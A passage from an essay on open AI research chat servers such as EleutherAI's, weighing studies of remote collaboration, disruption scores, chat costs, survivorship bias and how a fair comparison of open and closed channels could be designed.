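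Phang and colleagues compare EleutherAI's server to a laboratory where anyone can wander the halls and listen to others at work. The comparison fits some of its projects, such as the protein channel, where biologists and chemists joined programmers. BigScience's volunteers had fewer chances to come across other people's work because they could see only their own groups' channels.

Chance meetings are less useful once a project is expensive. A developer from Ai2, an American research institute, told Linåker and colleagues that a team has to plan collaborations before it starts building a model, because working with others changes the experiments so much. Collaborations that began by chance, for instance at a conference, usually stayed small.

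A larger question is whether people who work far apart have fewer new ideas. Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, compared teams whose members all worked in one city with teams spread over several. They used 20 million research papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents. To estimate how far a paper changed its field, they calculated a disruption score from later citations:

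D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only the references. If F is 10, B is 5 and R is 35, the score is (10 − 5) / (10 + 5 + 35), or 0.1. A high score means that later researchers cite the paper without also citing the work it was based on. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores 0.96, while the 2001 paper on the human genome scores −0.017.

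The share of papers with a score above zero fell from 28% to 22% as the distance between authors grew from zero to more than 600 kilometres. Much of this gap came from other differences between the teams. After adjusting for field, period, team size, experience and several other factors, the shares were 20.4% and 19.5%.

Lin and colleagues also studied the contribution statements of 89,575 papers. When the same scientist moved from an on-site team to a remote one, the chance that they had helped conceive the research fell from 63% to 51%, while the chance that they had performed experiments hardly changed. Authors with very different numbers of citations were also less likely to conceive research together in remote teams. This matters for open servers because they are supposed to connect beginners with experienced researchers.

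Others disagreed about what the results mean. According to Axios' *Remote collaborators don't generate as many breakthrough scientific ideas* (2023), the sociologist James Evans, who has worked with Wu, thought they showed a "huge premium" for creativity on site. But the journalist John Timmer pointed out that the cause of the correlation is unclear, since scientists may, for example, choose distant partners for projects that already have a clear plan. Erin Leahey, another sociologist, suggested that remote teams may do well at data analysis because they can divide it into small tasks. Open Assistant and Aya divided up their work for the same reason.

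Another study Frey co-wrote, *Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022), found a different result for recent years. It followed teams whose members moved from one institution to several. On average, such a team became 0.6 percentage points less likely to publish disruptive research, defined as a score in the top tenth, compared with a usual chance of about 10%. The effect was negative until 2010 and then became slightly positive, and after 2015 the increase was statistically significant.

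Chen and colleagues credit better technology, including Slack, which appeared in 2013. They found that the penalty for distance was smaller in countries with more broadband connections. They estimate that 31 subscriptions per 100 people would halve the penalty, though the evidence for this link was weak. They did not know which teams used Slack, so better video calls, shared documents or something else that changed in those years could explain the same result.

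The disruption score is also open to criticism. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) found that the score tends to fall when a paper has more references, because later papers are then more likely to cite at least one of them. Large teams cite more papers, which made them look less disruptive. When Huang and Xie randomly removed references until the lists were similar in length, large teams scored as more disruptive than small ones.

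Huang and Xie tested team size, not the distance between team members. But Lin and colleagues don't mention the number of references among the factors they adjusted for. If remote teams also cite more papers, some of the gap between them and on-site teams may come from how the score is calculated. Lin and colleagues' findings about who conceived the research don't depend on the score, so this criticism doesn't affect them.

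Neither study of distance applies directly to an open server. Two people who shared an office for ten years count as a remote team after one of them moves away, whereas most of EleutherAI's volunteers had never met each other. Few of them could have formed a team in one city, so their realistic alternative was often to work alone or not do the research at all.

Still, the best-known methods developed on EleutherAI's server partly fit Lin and colleagues' account. Su had devised rotary embeddings, and Conjecture had tried sparse autoencoders, before people on the server tested and extended them. VQGAN-CLIP began with one member's idea, though that member, Crowson, may have taken something from a conversation that nobody reprinted. People on the server seem to have been better at developing ideas than at producing them through group discussion, although three methods are too few to be sure.

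### Failed experiments and learning by watching

EleutherAI claims that people on its server shared negative results more freely. This is plausible, since writing "that didn't work" in a channel takes much less effort than writing a paper. But nobody has counted how often such a message stopped someone else from repeating the experiment.

The clearest accounts of failures, such as the oversight in GPT-NeoX-20B, are in papers and posts on the open web. The Ai2 developer valued learning how other teams had approached similar problems, because a team building a model has to make many choices. Researchers can share this knowledge in published training logs and reports without opening their chat to the public.

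There is better evidence that people learn by watching, since Hallahan went from lurker to lead author, but it is hard to know how typical that was. SpeakLeash's 3,500 passive members may include people who read every day as well as people who joined and forgot about it. Watching also wasn't enough for many of EleutherAI's newcomers.

Distance may make this kind of learning harder if experienced researchers develop the research ideas elsewhere and give beginners only the technical work. An open channel can help by letting beginners read the early arguments about what to study, but only if the experienced researchers have those arguments there rather than in private calls.

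### What chat costs the people who use it

Someone who answers a question in under four minutes has probably interrupted other work to do it. A programmer tracing a fault in a training run may lose much more time than the minute it takes to reply. Members can turn off notifications, but if all the experts do, newcomers wait longer for answers.

Overlapping conversations in one channel are also hard to follow. Shi and colleagues needed a senior researcher and six doctoral students to separate the 749 conversations they studied, and the best program scored only 0.47 out of 1 on one measure of accuracy. A newcomer reading old messages has to separate the conversations without training. More channels would reduce the confusion, but BigScience's separate groups communicated poorly with one another.

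Chat communities often depend on a few people. In three of the eight Gitter communities, most conversations centred on a single person, and in four they centred on several. Only the community for Ethereum, a blockchain platform, had no clear centre, but 82% of its participants asked questions without ever answering anyone else's. In the Deeplearning4j community, nearly half the participants had answered somebody. Shi and colleagues warn that a community with one central person is at risk if that person becomes inactive.

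Masakhane, a volunteer group that works on African languages and uses Slack, hired a community manager because volunteers kept leaving when their jobs or lives changed. EleutherAI had the same problem on a larger scale in 2022, when it slumped after several leaders left within months. Paying people can make them leave less often, but it also gives the paid staff more influence. EleutherAI's core team now has the final say on its two main software libraries, partly because careless changes could break the work of thousands of users.

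Wide participation in decisions also has drawbacks. The EleutherAI developer said that BigScience's committees took a lot of work and time, and that people compromised instead of agreeing. This judgement isn't neutral, because EleutherAI has always favoured a looser way of working, but BigScience's own participants also asked for more steering.

Time zones remain a problem even when people write instead of calling. The Gitter rooms were quietest between 01:00 and 06:00 UTC, which is 9 a.m. to 2 p.m. in Beijing. A developer there who got stuck after breakfast might have had to wait until late afternoon, when activity picked up in the European morning. Aya's organisers often held the same meeting in four time zones, and used Discord for people who couldn't attend. China's internet restrictions are another obstacle. A developer from Ant Group, a Chinese company, said his team worked on an internal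 system and uploaded its changes about once a week, so outsiders couldn't follow the work as it happened.

How much work moderators have depends more on what people submit than on how many members a server has. Moderating the AI Alignment Slack was manageable despite its thousands of members, while Open Assistant's few moderators had a lot of text to check, some of it possibly from automated tools. A research server with few spammers may need less of this checking, but someone still has to settle arguments and help people find the right channel.

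### The groups that leave a record

Most of the evidence comes from groups that succeeded. Members of a server who train a model or publish a paper usually write about how they did it, but nobody writes a retrospective when ten people start a server, talk for three weeks and lose interest. For example, there is no public account of how the mechanistic interpretability server's first project ended. The Ant Group developer told Linåker and colleagues that many open-source AI projects disappear after a month or two.

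Looking only at successful servers can make openness seem far more effective than it is. Suppose people start 100 open research servers and five publish good papers. Those five groups may credit their success to working in public, but the other 95 worked in public too. A reader who sees only the five papers can't tell how often the same approach failed.

Benefits can also go unrecorded. A student may learn enough on a short-lived server to get a job, or a researcher may drop a bad idea after one conversation, but neither event produces a paper that names the server.

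The outside studies have similar weaknesses. Linåker and colleagues started with the 250 most downloaded models of a certain kind on Hugging Face, then added community projects they already knew. They acknowledge that this may have left out small and failed projects. They interviewed developers rather than ordinary contributors, and warn that interviewees may have misremembered events or described their projects too favourably. Shi and colleagues chose the Gitter community with the most participants in each of eight fields. Ding and colleagues chose three communities partly because they had public documents and meetings, so groups that kept poor records could not be selected.

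Insiders wrote many of the most detailed accounts of the AI projects, and they were less likely to hear from people who left. They also chose which failures to describe, and a forgotten checkpoint is more interesting to write about than volunteers who gradually stopped contributing.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair study would choose its servers before anyone knew which would succeed. Researchers could follow every new AI research server announced in a given year, both open and invite-only, for two years. They would record each group's computing power, paid staff and experienced members, because these could easily matter more than openness. They would also need to contact people who left.

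The number of papers would be a poor measure by itself, because one group might publish three weak papers while another spends the same time finding a serious error in a widely used dataset. The researchers could also measure how long it took to fix mistakes, whether others could repeat the results, and how many beginners later did their own research. Outsiders who didn't know which groups were open should judge the quality of the work.

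An experiment would be better still. A program the size of SPAR, with more than 130 projects, could ask its teams to accept either an open or a closed channel, then assign the channels at random. Each team would have the same kind of mentor and the same amount of time, so a difference in results would be much easier to attribute to the channel. Teams with dangerous or confidential findings would have to be excluded.

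Even 130 teams might be too few to settle the question by counting papers. Suppose 30% of the closed teams published a paper. With 65 teams on each side, a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if about 54% of the open teams published one. Openness is unlikely to have such a large effect in three months. The organisers could learn more by asking every team to note each time a message from outside the team changed an experiment, and what the team would otherwise have done.
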